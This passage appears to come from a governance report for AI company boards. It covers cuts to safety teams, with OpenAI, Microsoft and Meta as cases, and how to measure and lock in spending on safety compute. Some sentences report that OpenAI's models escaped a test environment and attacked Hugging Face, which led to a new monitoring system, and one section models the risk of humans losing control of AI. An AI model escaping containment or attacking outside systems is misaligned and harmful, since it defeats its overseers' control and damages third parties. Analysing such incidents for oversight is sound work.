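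The federal investigators gave a specific account of the cuts and had less reason than BP to play them down. But investigators who start from an explosion will look for earlier cuts, and nobody investigates refineries that made similar cuts without an accident. Texas City therefore shows how budget cuts can lead to a disaster, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to make companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, job losses and budget cuts affect safety. An AI company's board could impose the same rule on managers without waiting for a regulator. Under such a rule, BP would have had to explain in writing in 1999 why one operator could safely do the work of two.

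### Layoffs at social media companies

Social media companies employ trust and safety teams to write rules for users, remove harmful posts and build the software that finds them. Many of these companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, when advertising weakened and borrowing became more expensive.

Twitter, now called X, made the deepest cuts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees within days. Australia's online safety regulator later used its legal powers to obtain figures on the company's safety staff. By the end of May 2023, the company had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by 30 per cent, a smaller cut than in its overall workforce. But it had cut the number of engineers working on trust and safety by 80 per cent, from 279 to 55.

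A director who saw only the first number might have thought Twitter was protecting its safety work. Moderators can apply existing rules for some time after most of the engineers have gone, but they will struggle with new kinds of abuse. An AI company could likewise keep the staff who run standard tests and lose those who invent new ones.

Meta announced 21,000 job cuts across the company between November 2022 and March 2023. CNBC reported that the cuts ended a fact-checking project that had taken about half a year to build. Meta was profitable throughout, but its share price fell by more than half during 2022, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called 2023 the company's "year of efficiency".

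Twitter's case was unusual because its new owner had heavy debts and also disagreed with many of the old rules. The cuts coincided with a fall in income, a change of leadership and a change of purpose, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has the longest public record of creating and reorganising AI safety teams. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, which aimed to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was chief scientist at the time, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

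OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both its leaders resigned, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, the team never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

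According to these people, OpenAI reviewed its allocation of compute every quarter, and Superalignment got far less than 20 per cent each time. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team never learned how the company would calculate the 20 per cent or spread it over the four years. Managers could therefore leave the pledge out of each quarter's allocation, when other teams had more urgent uses for the chips, without having to cancel it.

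Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. They said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the programme depended on Sutskever's standing, but if the other source is right, OpenAI never properly funded the pledge, even while he was in favour.

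In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said that the commitment had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligent systems, whereas in the letter it described the purpose as AI safety in general, which could include tests of current products that it would have run anyway. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the commitment. Even if its reading is right, it left its main team for the promised research short of compute.

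Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the resignations by calling for rigorous testing of models in development, "a very tight feedback loop", and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This changed the safety work itself as well as how it was organised, shifting it away from long-term research that no customer asks for.

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. A month earlier it had apparently formed a Mission Alignment team, whose stated purpose was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". It closed that team in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). The team's leader became the company's "chief futurist", and the other six or seven members moved to different parts of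 the company. A spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganisation and said that the members were doing similar work, but could not say where. The team was so small that its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety as a whole. The spokesperson's uncertainty is more worrying, because a company that has deliberately moved safety work should know where it went.

In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. That month, July 2026, OpenAI was also dealing with a serious failure in which its own models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

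The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had created the team in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

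OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both describe a similar division of the work but disagree about whether the team still exists. If one executive now runs research and safety, a director would also want to know whether Jain reports to that person, and who makes the decision if a research deadline conflicts with a safety test.

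### Other AI companies

Like OpenAI, Microsoft has moved safety staff into other teams. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and dismissed the rest in March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had told the team there was intense pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall.

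Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its technology. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish one until August.

Some programmes have grown under pressure. Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023, while hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. Mergers often give managers a reason to cut overlapping teams, but DeepMind's advanced AI safety researchers reported in 2024 that their group had grown by more than a third in 2023. This self-reported figure covers staff but not compute. Google's income was also rising, so the example doesn't show how the group would fare if money were short.

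In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to put software security ahead of new features. The company stopped work on Windows for about two months to train its engineers and review their code, and from 2004 it required its products to go through a standard security process. The Trustworthy Computing group, which led this work, lasted through the recession of 2008 and 2009. Microsoft dissolved it in 2014, during a round of layoffs, and moved many of its staff into the engineering and legal departments.

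The security process continued after the group was broken up. But in 2024 a US government review board, investigating a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service, called the company's security culture inadequate and said the company had drifted away from Gates's priorities. The reorganisation had happened ten years earlier, so no one can confidently blame it. Still, the case suggests that a company can keep a safety procedure for years after the people who could insist on its importance have dispersed.

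| Team | Promise or task | Lifetime | Stated reason for the change | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Align superintelligent AI, with 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023 | July 2023 to May 2024 | Closer links between safety work and models in development | Staff moved; OpenAI says it is keeping the compute pledge across the company |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values | About September 2024 to February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Six or seven people in similar work, in teams that OpenAI did not name |
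| OpenAI, Preparedness | Assess and contain catastrophic risks | October 2023 to July 2026 in press reports; OpenAI says it still exists | Reportedly, streamlining before a share sale | Separate leaders for each kind of risk, under the head of safety |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Help product teams apply principles for responsible AI | About 30 people in 2020; closed in March 2023 | Company-wide job cuts | The Office of Responsible AI |
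| Meta, Responsible AI | Study and reduce harm from Meta's AI | Until November 2023 | Bringing staff closer to product development | Most staff, within the generative AI group |

### Dismantling or integration?

The closures in the table have two plausible explanations. The companies may be dismantling safety programmes that slow them down, and reassigning the staff because open dismissals would look bad. Or they may be moving safety work to where engineers make decisions, because nobody in product development reads the papers a separate team writes. The press release and the organisation chart would look much the same in either case.

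The best evidence of whether safety work has survived a reorganisation is whether people are still doing it. Suppose a team ran four kinds of test on every model and studied two questions about future systems. A year after the reorganisation, a board can check whether someone still runs all four tests and whether anyone still studies the two questions. Checking each item separately matters because an average over the whole programme could hide the loss of the research. If the tests have survived and the research has stopped, the company has integrated the part that helps it sell products and dismantled the rest.

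Compute records are almost as useful, because they are hard to reinterpret later. Managers can describe nearly any engineer as doing safety work, but a board can check in a log of which jobs ran on which chips whether the former team's experiments continued. The log should start at least two quarters before the reorganisation. If managers had cut the team's compute before closing it, a comparison starting on the day it closed would make the new arrangement look generous.

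Who wanted the change also matters. Safety staff may ask to join product teams because those teams ignore them. A written proposal from the safety staff, dated before any talk of savings, would be strong evidence of integration. A plan that the finance department drew up in the same month as a hiring freeze would be evidence against it. The timing alone proves little, since companies under strain reorganise many departments at once.

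To judge whether safety teams are reorganised unusually often, a board also needs to know how long other teams last. Mission Alignment lasted about 17 months, but a fast-growing AI company may reorganise its product teams just as often. The personnel department could work out the typical lifetime of each kind of team in an afternoon. If safety teams last half as long as other teams of the same size, calling the reorganisations routine doesn't adequately explain the difference.

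By these standards, Superalignment looks more like dismantling. Several anonymous sources, some of whom may have been angry, said managers had refused the team compute for months before closing it. OpenAI then announced a shift away from the kind of research the team had done. OpenAI could answer the sources' claim by publishing the compute figures. Microsoft's ethics and society team is a partial case, because its last members lost their jobs but a central office survived. Meta's staff kept their jobs, but Meta has published too little about their later work to show whether they kept the same task.

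Preparedness is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI has named a responsible executive and separate leaders for the main risks, which is more than it offered for Mission Alignment. Constantin objects that no single team now looks at all the risks together. That would matter if a model were only moderately dangerous in each area but could combine its abilities, for example by breaking into a laboratory's computers to steal a pathogen's design. A director could test the objection by asking who wrote the last assessment that covered all the risks together, and whether that person had the time and compute to do more than compile the separate reports.

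## How can a board measure what is spent on safety?

A director who asks whether the safety staff have enough compute will often get a percentage. This safety share is safety spending or safety compute divided by a stated total, called the base, such as all research compute. Managers can raise the share without saying anything false by counting more work as safety or by choosing a smaller base.

### Money, staff time and compute

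A board can measure safety spending in money, which combines salaries, chips and outside contracts in one figure, and the finance department already tracks spending. But US accounting rules require a company to report only its total research and development expense, so managers have to compile the safety figure themselves. Price changes also distort the figure. If a company raises its safety researchers' pay by 30 per cent to stop rivals from hiring them, it spends more on safety and gets the same work. If chips become cheaper, it can spend less and run more experiments.

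Staff time measures the work more closely, especially for research that takes more thought than computing. Headcount is only a rough guide to staff time, since someone listed on the safety team may spend half the week on a product launch. AI has made headcount even less informative. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. A safety team of 50 people with plenty of agents, which run on compute, may now do more than a team of 100 without them.

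Compute is harder to misreport than most other inputs. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But Anthropic also cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. For example, a researcher may find a flaw in the argument for releasing a model while using very little compute.

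A board needs to know the safety programme's share of the staff budget, the compute budget and total spending, because a cut can show up in one measure and not in another. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, $8 billion of it on compute and $2 billion on staff. The safety programme gets 8 per cent of the staff budget ($160 million) and 3 per cent of the compute budget ($240 million), or 4 per cent of total spending. Managers then give half of the programme's compute to another team. The programme keeps the same people and the same 8 per cent of the staff budget, but its share of the compute budget falls to 1.5 per cent and its share of total spending to 2.8 per cent.

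### Work that serves both safety and the product

All these measures depend on what the company counts as safety work, and some training is hard to classify. After training a model on large amounts of text, a company trains it further to follow instructions. People or other models compare the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This makes the model more useful to customers and more likely to refuse a dangerous request. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop the method, which later made ChatGPT possible. A company that counted all such training as safety work could report a very large safety share, but one that counted none would leave out some of the work that does most to prevent everyday harm.

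*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that most research will mix safety work with capability work (work that makes models more powerful). The group doubts that a regulator could separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about each project and partly because many cases really are ambiguous. Directors can ask more questions than a regulator, but they also depend on managers' descriptions.

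Companies and researchers have proposed different rules for classifying mixed work, which advances both safety and capabilities. According to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic classifies work as capability work if it serves both aims equally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has a stricter rule, counting a project as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. A project that is mostly about safety but slightly improves the product would presumably count as safety work under Anthropic's rule and as capability work under the paper's. A board therefore can't compare two companies' safety shares until it knows how each treats mixed work.

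A strict rule for what counts as safety spending is harder to abuse, but it gives a company no credit for safety work that also helps customers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses a similar problem in laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. It calls for accounting standards that leave little room for gaming but don't discourage companies from reducing risk. A board that rewards managers for a high share of safety spending under a strict rule could push them towards research that product teams can't use.

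AI Futures Project would let a company count compute towards a required minimum only if it published the code and results, apart from exceptions approved in advance. Nobody would need to classify projects, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group admits that researchers might keep the company's best code out of their experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the safety work less relevant. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a test showing exactly how a model can help someone make a pathogen.

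A board can leave these questions open and ask managers to report mixed work on a separate line, and to name any large project that has moved between lines since the last report. This will make it much harder for managers to increase the safety total by relabelling work.

### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures for the company's own safety compute. About 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, which is the study of how models work internally. About 12 per cent of the compute used for research driven by AI agents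 went to safety. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative, which fits its decision to count work evenly mixed between safety and capability research as capability research.

The 12 per cent is a share of the compute used for AI-driven research, and the 6 per cent is a share of all research compute, so a reader can't add them or treat them as the ends of a range. If both figures are right, AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because otherwise 12 per cent of its compute would be more than 6 per cent of all research compute. Neither percentage counts the compute used to serve customers. If research used 70 per cent of Anthropic's total compute, 6 per cent of research compute would be about 4 per cent of the total.

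These distinctions are easy to lose. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources had gone to "safety monitoring". That sentence merges two figures with different bases into one range, replaces research compute with all compute, and narrows safety research to monitoring. A director who reads a one-line summary of the company's own figures could be misled in the same way.

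A single week is also a very small sample. Training a large model takes a lot of compute for weeks or months and then stops. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, 6 of them for safety, and a training run that took 25 of the 100 then ends. If the company then uses that compute to serve customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 8 per cent, although the safety staff have gained nothing. Evaluations probably cause a swing the other way, since staff run most of them shortly before a release. Anthropic also chose which week to report. It deserves credit for publishing the number, and it plans to let embedded outside evaluators check such figures, but one week in July is not enough to tell whether its safety programme is growing.

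Anthropic suggests that other companies regularly publish similar measurements, though it acknowledges that there is no standard method. It also expects its own figures to change if companies agree to slow development together.

### Logging and classifying compute

Dean and Larsen describe in detail a method designed to let outsiders verify that AI companies have slowed down by moving compute away from capability research. A board could use it to find out how its own company uses its chips.

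The company begins by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records how long the job ran, on what type of chip, and who was responsible for it. For a research job, the company also keeps the code and data, and records which AI agent started the job and which jobs and agents the job then started. Without those links, a reviewer could approve a small safety experiment and never see the much larger jobs that an agent launched from it. For customer use, the company records which model ran and whether the conversation was later used for training.

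Next, the company adds up the entries in a common unit such as H100-hours, because an hour on a new chip can do several times as much work as an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capability work from everything else. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define it precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make its models much more capable with compute it has classed as something else.

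The company also estimates its idle compute: spare chips kept for breakdowns, chips out of service, and new racks not yet in use. If it left these out, the categories wouldn't add up to the chips it controls, and managers could hide work in the gap.

The company then publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip conversion rates, any discrepancies it couldn't resolve and an estimate of its error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it didn't count as capability work, with projects that use more compute more likely to be selected. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully.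 Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

### One company, four safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company. It uses 19 per cent of its compute to serve customers and another 2 per cent on customer use that feeds back into training. Safeguard classifiers, models that check for misuse, take 4 per cent. Capability research takes 64 per cent, other research 4 per cent, and the remaining 7 per cent is idle.

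Suppose all the "other research" is safety research, though in a real company some of it might not be. Managers could then choose among at least four figures for safety's share.

| What managers count as safety | Base | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research | All research compute (68) | about 6% |
| Other research and safeguard classifiers | All compute (100) | 8% |
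| Other research and safeguard classifiers | Research compute and classifiers (72) | about 11% |

Each share is accurate and describes the same chips over the same period. A company that reported 4 per cent one year and 11 per cent the next might have changed only how it calculated the share.

The base can also change because the business changes. In 2025, research fell to about half of OpenAI's compute. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an estimate of about three quarters for 2024. A safety team with a steady 4 per cent of all compute would have seen its share of research compute rise from about 5 to 8 per cent, only because customers were using a larger share of the total.

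When a company is growing fast, a board needs to know both how much computing power a safety team has and what share of the company's total that is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a team whose share was halved would still have twice as much computing power as before, while a team whose computing power stayed the same would have lost three quarters of its share.

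Contracts also affect how much compute managers can assign to safety. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to AI companies' models from their own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. The AI company may be unable to switch those chips to research. If so, including them in its total compute makes the safety share look smaller, even though managers could not have given them to safety staff. Safety's share of the compute that managers can reassign is therefore a better measure of their choices.

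### Loopholes and errors

Dean and Larsen worry most about two of the loopholes they describe. The first is that a company can use outside compute that never enters its log. In an example from AI Futures Project, another firm uses the company's models to generate training data and sends the data back. The second is that the company can class capability work as something else. Dean and Larsen point out that this can happen without deliberate deception once the company has a target to meet. A manager who gives each of a hundred doubtful projects the more convenient label may not feel dishonest about any of them. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they aren't doing either.

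They also concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that further audit measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That may be good enough for their purpose, since the slowdown in their example cuts capability work from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent.

It is much too coarse for measuring safety research. An error of 6 per cent of all compute would be larger than the 4 per cent that the imaginary company spends on other research, so an auditor could fail to notice if that research stopped entirely. A board has an easier task than an outside auditor who must account for every chip. It can ask someone independent of the safety budget to find out what each of the largest projects on the safety list is for, and there may be only a few dozen of them.

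### Running old safeguards and developing new ones

In the table above, the safety share doubles when managers include safeguard classifiers. A company can fairly count these classifiers because they protect people. But running a safeguard is an operating cost, like paying guards at a warehouse, and it tends to rise and fall with the amount of work the company has to protect. By contrast, managers decide in each budget how much to spend on research into new safeguards.

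In August 2026, OpenAI gave a figure for the cost of running a new system to monitor its riskiest work, which it introduced after its models broke into Hugging Face. The system adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. The figure is not a share of all OpenAI's compute, and it is unrelated to the 20 per cent that the company promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

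The total compute a company uses for monitoring depends on how much work the monitors cover. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute before adding monitoring. If monitoring 10 of those units takes 2 more, monitoring 50 takes 10. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings by November 2026, so its coverage has probably grown in this way. Such growth improves safety, but it could also multiply a reported safety share several times over even if the company runs no new experiments.

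Combining spending on safety research and safeguards in one figure can give managers bad incentives. If researchers found a way to monitor models just as well with half the compute, the company's safety share would fall. Managers could also move compute from research to monitoring without changing the total. A company that spent 4 per cent of its compute on research and 4 per cent on safeguards could change this to 2 and 6 per cent and still report 8 per cent to its board. This would be tempting in a bad year, because few outsiders would notice the lost research.

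Evaluations raise the same difficulty. Running existing tests on every new model is operating a safeguard, but finding out what those tests miss is research. Anthropic's 6 per cent includes evaluations, and a board given a similar figure would want to know how much of it was spent running existing tests.

### How much would be enough?

Nobody has measured how much risk an extra percentage point of compute spent on safety removes, so every proposed minimum is a matter of judgement. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. Comparing that directly with Anthropic's 6 per cent would be unfair, because the proposal was for a share of money rather than compute and covered ethical use as well as safety. Still, the gap is probably too wide for definitions alone to explain.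 The proposal is useful mainly as a record of what prominent researchers were asking for at the time.

AI Futures Project suggests that US regulators begin by requiring companies to use 5 per cent of all their compute for safety research that they publish. This share is small enough that little harm would follow if companies used it all for capability work instead. Regulators would later raise the minimum to perhaps 25 per cent, while requiring companies to use 70 per cent to serve customers. That would leave 5 per cent for capability research, so safety's 25 per cent of all compute would be 83 per cent of research compute. The proposal is part of a plan to slow AI development, so it doesn't show how much one company could spend on safety while its rivals carried on at full speed.

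Gan considers who should give up compute if a company does more safety research. In the model, a single company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If the company never changes the split, there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator wants to minimise that chance, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no stage of progress may arrive more than a year late.

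Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their services immediately but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also exposes people to the risks of each stage for longer. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it is finished. The wait for those chips often determines which source is better. If customers could use nearly all of them, the delay would deprive customers of a lot of compute, so the safety compute should come from customers. If they could use few of them, it should come from capability research. In the main version of the model, the better source switches from capability research to customers when customers would end up with 63.5 per cent of all compute.

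If capability research already takes more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute, giving up one percentage point delays it so little that extra safety compute should always come from there. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That suggests Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, though the 73 per cent also includes serving free users and the company's internal use of its models.

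In the model, customers can pay for the company to devote a constant share of nearly 15 per cent of its compute to safety research, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the company instead starts with more than a third and gradually returns to 5 per cent, the chance falls to 51 per cent at the same cost to customers, because early discoveries reduce all later danger.

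Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by AI Futures Project and presents the results as consequences of such judgements, not as estimates. The results also depend heavily on other assumptions. Gan assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses every chip and that the managers have no aims of their own, which is very different from the position of a board wondering whether to trust its managers' figures.

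The case for spending early is also open to dispute. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in development, when more capable AI can help with safety research. For the main version, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout, and finds that the advice to spend early could reverse only if that productivity more than tripled over the period. Researchers who expect AI to do most of their work soon may find such an increase plausible. Either way, a falling safety share isn't necessarily a bad sign, but managers who defend a fall by saying they spent early should be able to show the board a plan from before the fall.

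A director can use Gan's question without accepting the numbers, and ask managers which team would lose compute if the safety programme needed five more percentage points of it next quarter. If managers have never considered this, the safety staff probably get only the compute that other teams don't use.

A board would do better to judge whether safety spending is enough by the work it has to cover than by a percentage. The safety staff can estimate the people and compute they need to finish every required test before the next release and to study the most serious risks on the company's list. The board can then compare this estimate with the budget. The staff have a reason to ask for too much, so directors should also ask them which item they would give up first and what the company would fail to learn without it.

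### The figures to request every quarter

A safety share is more useful for detecting change than for judging whether spending is adequate. To detect change, a board needs a quarterly report of the same measures, calculated the same way each time. The table shows part of such a report for an imaginary company, in millions of H100-hours.

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1,000 | 1,500 |
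| All research compute | 600 | 800 |
| Safety research: budget | 40 | 50 |
| Safety research: actual use | 40 | 30 |
| Running existing safeguards | 40 | 90 |
| Compute that safety staff requested and managers refused | 2 | 25 |

If managers reported only the combined share of compute used for safety research and safeguards, the board would see 8 per cent in both quarters. But compute for safety research fell by 25 per cent while the company's total compute grew by 50 per cent. Safety research therefore fell from 4 to 2 per cent of all compute, and from nearly 7 to less than 4 per cent of research compute. The company would need to report money and staff time in similar detail.

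The definitions should fit on a page, and the board should approve them. They should cover how the company counts mixed work, idle chips, and compute that its cloud partners control. Managers will sometimes have good reasons to change a definition as the research changes. When they change one, they should recalculate at least the previous four quarters, as accountants do when a company changes its accounting policy, so directors can see how much of any increase comes from the new definition.

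Comparing the budget with actual use can reveal cuts that nobody proposed to the board. In the table, managers raised the safety research budget from 40 to 50, so a director who saw only the annual plan would have approved an increase. But actual use fell 20 short of the budget. The shortfall could have an innocent cause, such as a late chip delivery or a project that ended early. If chips arrived late, though, other research teams should have fallen short of their budgets by a similar proportion.

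Refused requests help the board distinguish these explanations. Safety staff who used less than their budget and asked for nothing more may not have needed the rest, but if they asked for 25 units and managers refused, they did need it. For each large refusal, the log should give the date, the amount, the purpose, who refused the request, and how the company used the chips instead. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers reportedly had many such requests turned down, and this kind of log would have let the board see the pattern within two or three quarters.

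A quarter with no refused requests for compute may mean that safety researchers got what they needed, or that they stopped asking because they expected a refusal. A director can find out which by asking a few of them, without their managers present, what experiment they would run with twice the compute and whether they have ever asked to run it.

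## Which multi-year commitments are hard to withdraw?

Quarterly figures can show a board that managers have cut safety research, but only after the cut. A company can try to prevent such cuts by committing money or compute to safety several years ahead. This commitment is easy to announce in a good year, and the people who announce it may have left by the time it becomes hard to keep.

### Why a promise made in good times fails in bad ones

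Suppose a company promises to spend $100 million a year on safety research for five years. In the first year it has plenty of cash, and moving the money to another project would gain it only $20 million. Breaking the promise would embarrass the company in front of staff and customers, which would cost it perhaps $30 million, so managers keep the promise. In the third year revenue falls, and the company could use the $100 million to avoid defaulting on a loan. Avoiding default is worth $150 million to the company, and the embarrassment would still cost only $30 million, so managers break the promise, although they may have been sincere when they made it.

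The cost of withdrawal is what a company or its leaders would lose, in money, legal position or control, by abandoning a commitment. A commitment is credible if this cost exceeds the gain from withdrawing in the worst year the company is likely to face. In this example, the cost would have to exceed $150 million for the promise to survive the third year. A cost that is high enough only for an average year is of little use, because hardly anyone wants to break the promise then.

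In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied how companies assure each other that they will keep their promises. A supplier that builds a plant to serve one customer may lose its investment if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting what Williamson called a hostage, something valuable that it forfeits if it cancels. The hostage discourages the customer from cancelling, and it also helps the supplier choose between customers beforehand, because a customer that expects to cancel will be reluctant to post one. Directors can test managers' promises in the same way. If managers say they would never cut the safety budget but object to any penalty for cutting it, the directors have some reason to doubt the promise.

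Williamson also saw that the holder of a hostage, meaning something valuable pledged to back a promise, might seize it on a pretext. The safest hostage is therefore worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. If an AI company had to pay a rival whenever it missed a safety target, the rival would have a reason to allege a breach over even a trivial shortfall. Paying an unconnected charity instead would cost the company just as much and remove that incentive.

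### Who can undo a commitment

How hard a commitment is to withdraw depends largely on who must agree to the withdrawal. The table lists commitments roughly from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Managers | Usually nobody | Embarrassment, resignations, perhaps a claim that the company misled people |
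| Board resolution | The board, by a new vote | The board | Managers must answer to directors; outsiders have no claim |
| Contract | Both parties together | The other party | Damages for the other party's loss |
| Money in an irrevocable trust | Nobody at the company, once it has paid | Trustees and courts | The company has already given up the money |
| Court-approved settlement | The court, or the board where the terms allow | The people who sued, through the court | Court orders, and penalties for disobeying them |
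| Statute | The legislature | A regulator or public prosecutor | Fines or orders |

A board resolution is more useful than its low ranking suggests, because it requires managers to come to the board before they cut any part of the programme. But the same directors can reverse it at a single meeting, and a new owner can replace the directors.

A contract works only if the other party cares whether the company performs, so contracts work well for loans but badly for safety research. A large customer could insist that an AI company spend a minimum amount on safety. But if the company stopped its research into rare disasters, the customer could show hardly any loss of its own, and a court would award it very little. The two sides could agree on damages in advance, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far larger than the likely loss. The customer could also give up the clause in return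 for a discount. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a better reason to insist on the research.

### Meta's trust for its Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its hardest decisions about what people may post on its platforms. It put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in July 2022. According to the Oversight Board, the contributions are irrevocable and the trust can use them only to fund, manage and oversee the Board's work. When Meta began its mass layoffs four months after the second promise, managers looking for savings could not take back money already in the trust.

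The trust does not protect money that Meta has yet to promise. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters (cited in Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). In May 2026 it added more, which the Board's co-chair, Carozza, says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* will keep the Board running through 2028. Tolomia wrote that Meta had not disclosed the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts it at $13 million, also citing Reuters. If that figure is right, it would cover less than half a year at the 2024 rate, so the Board either had savings or plans to spend less. In any case, the Board needs Meta to renew its funding every few years, which gives it a reason to avoid annoying Meta when a renewal is due.

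The money doesn't guarantee influence either. Meta has agreed to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the Board's advice on policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later complained that it had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure. Carozza reports that Meta has promised to keep referring difficult cases and responding publicly to recommendations. Those promises are separate from the trust, so Meta could break them while leaving the trust's money in place.

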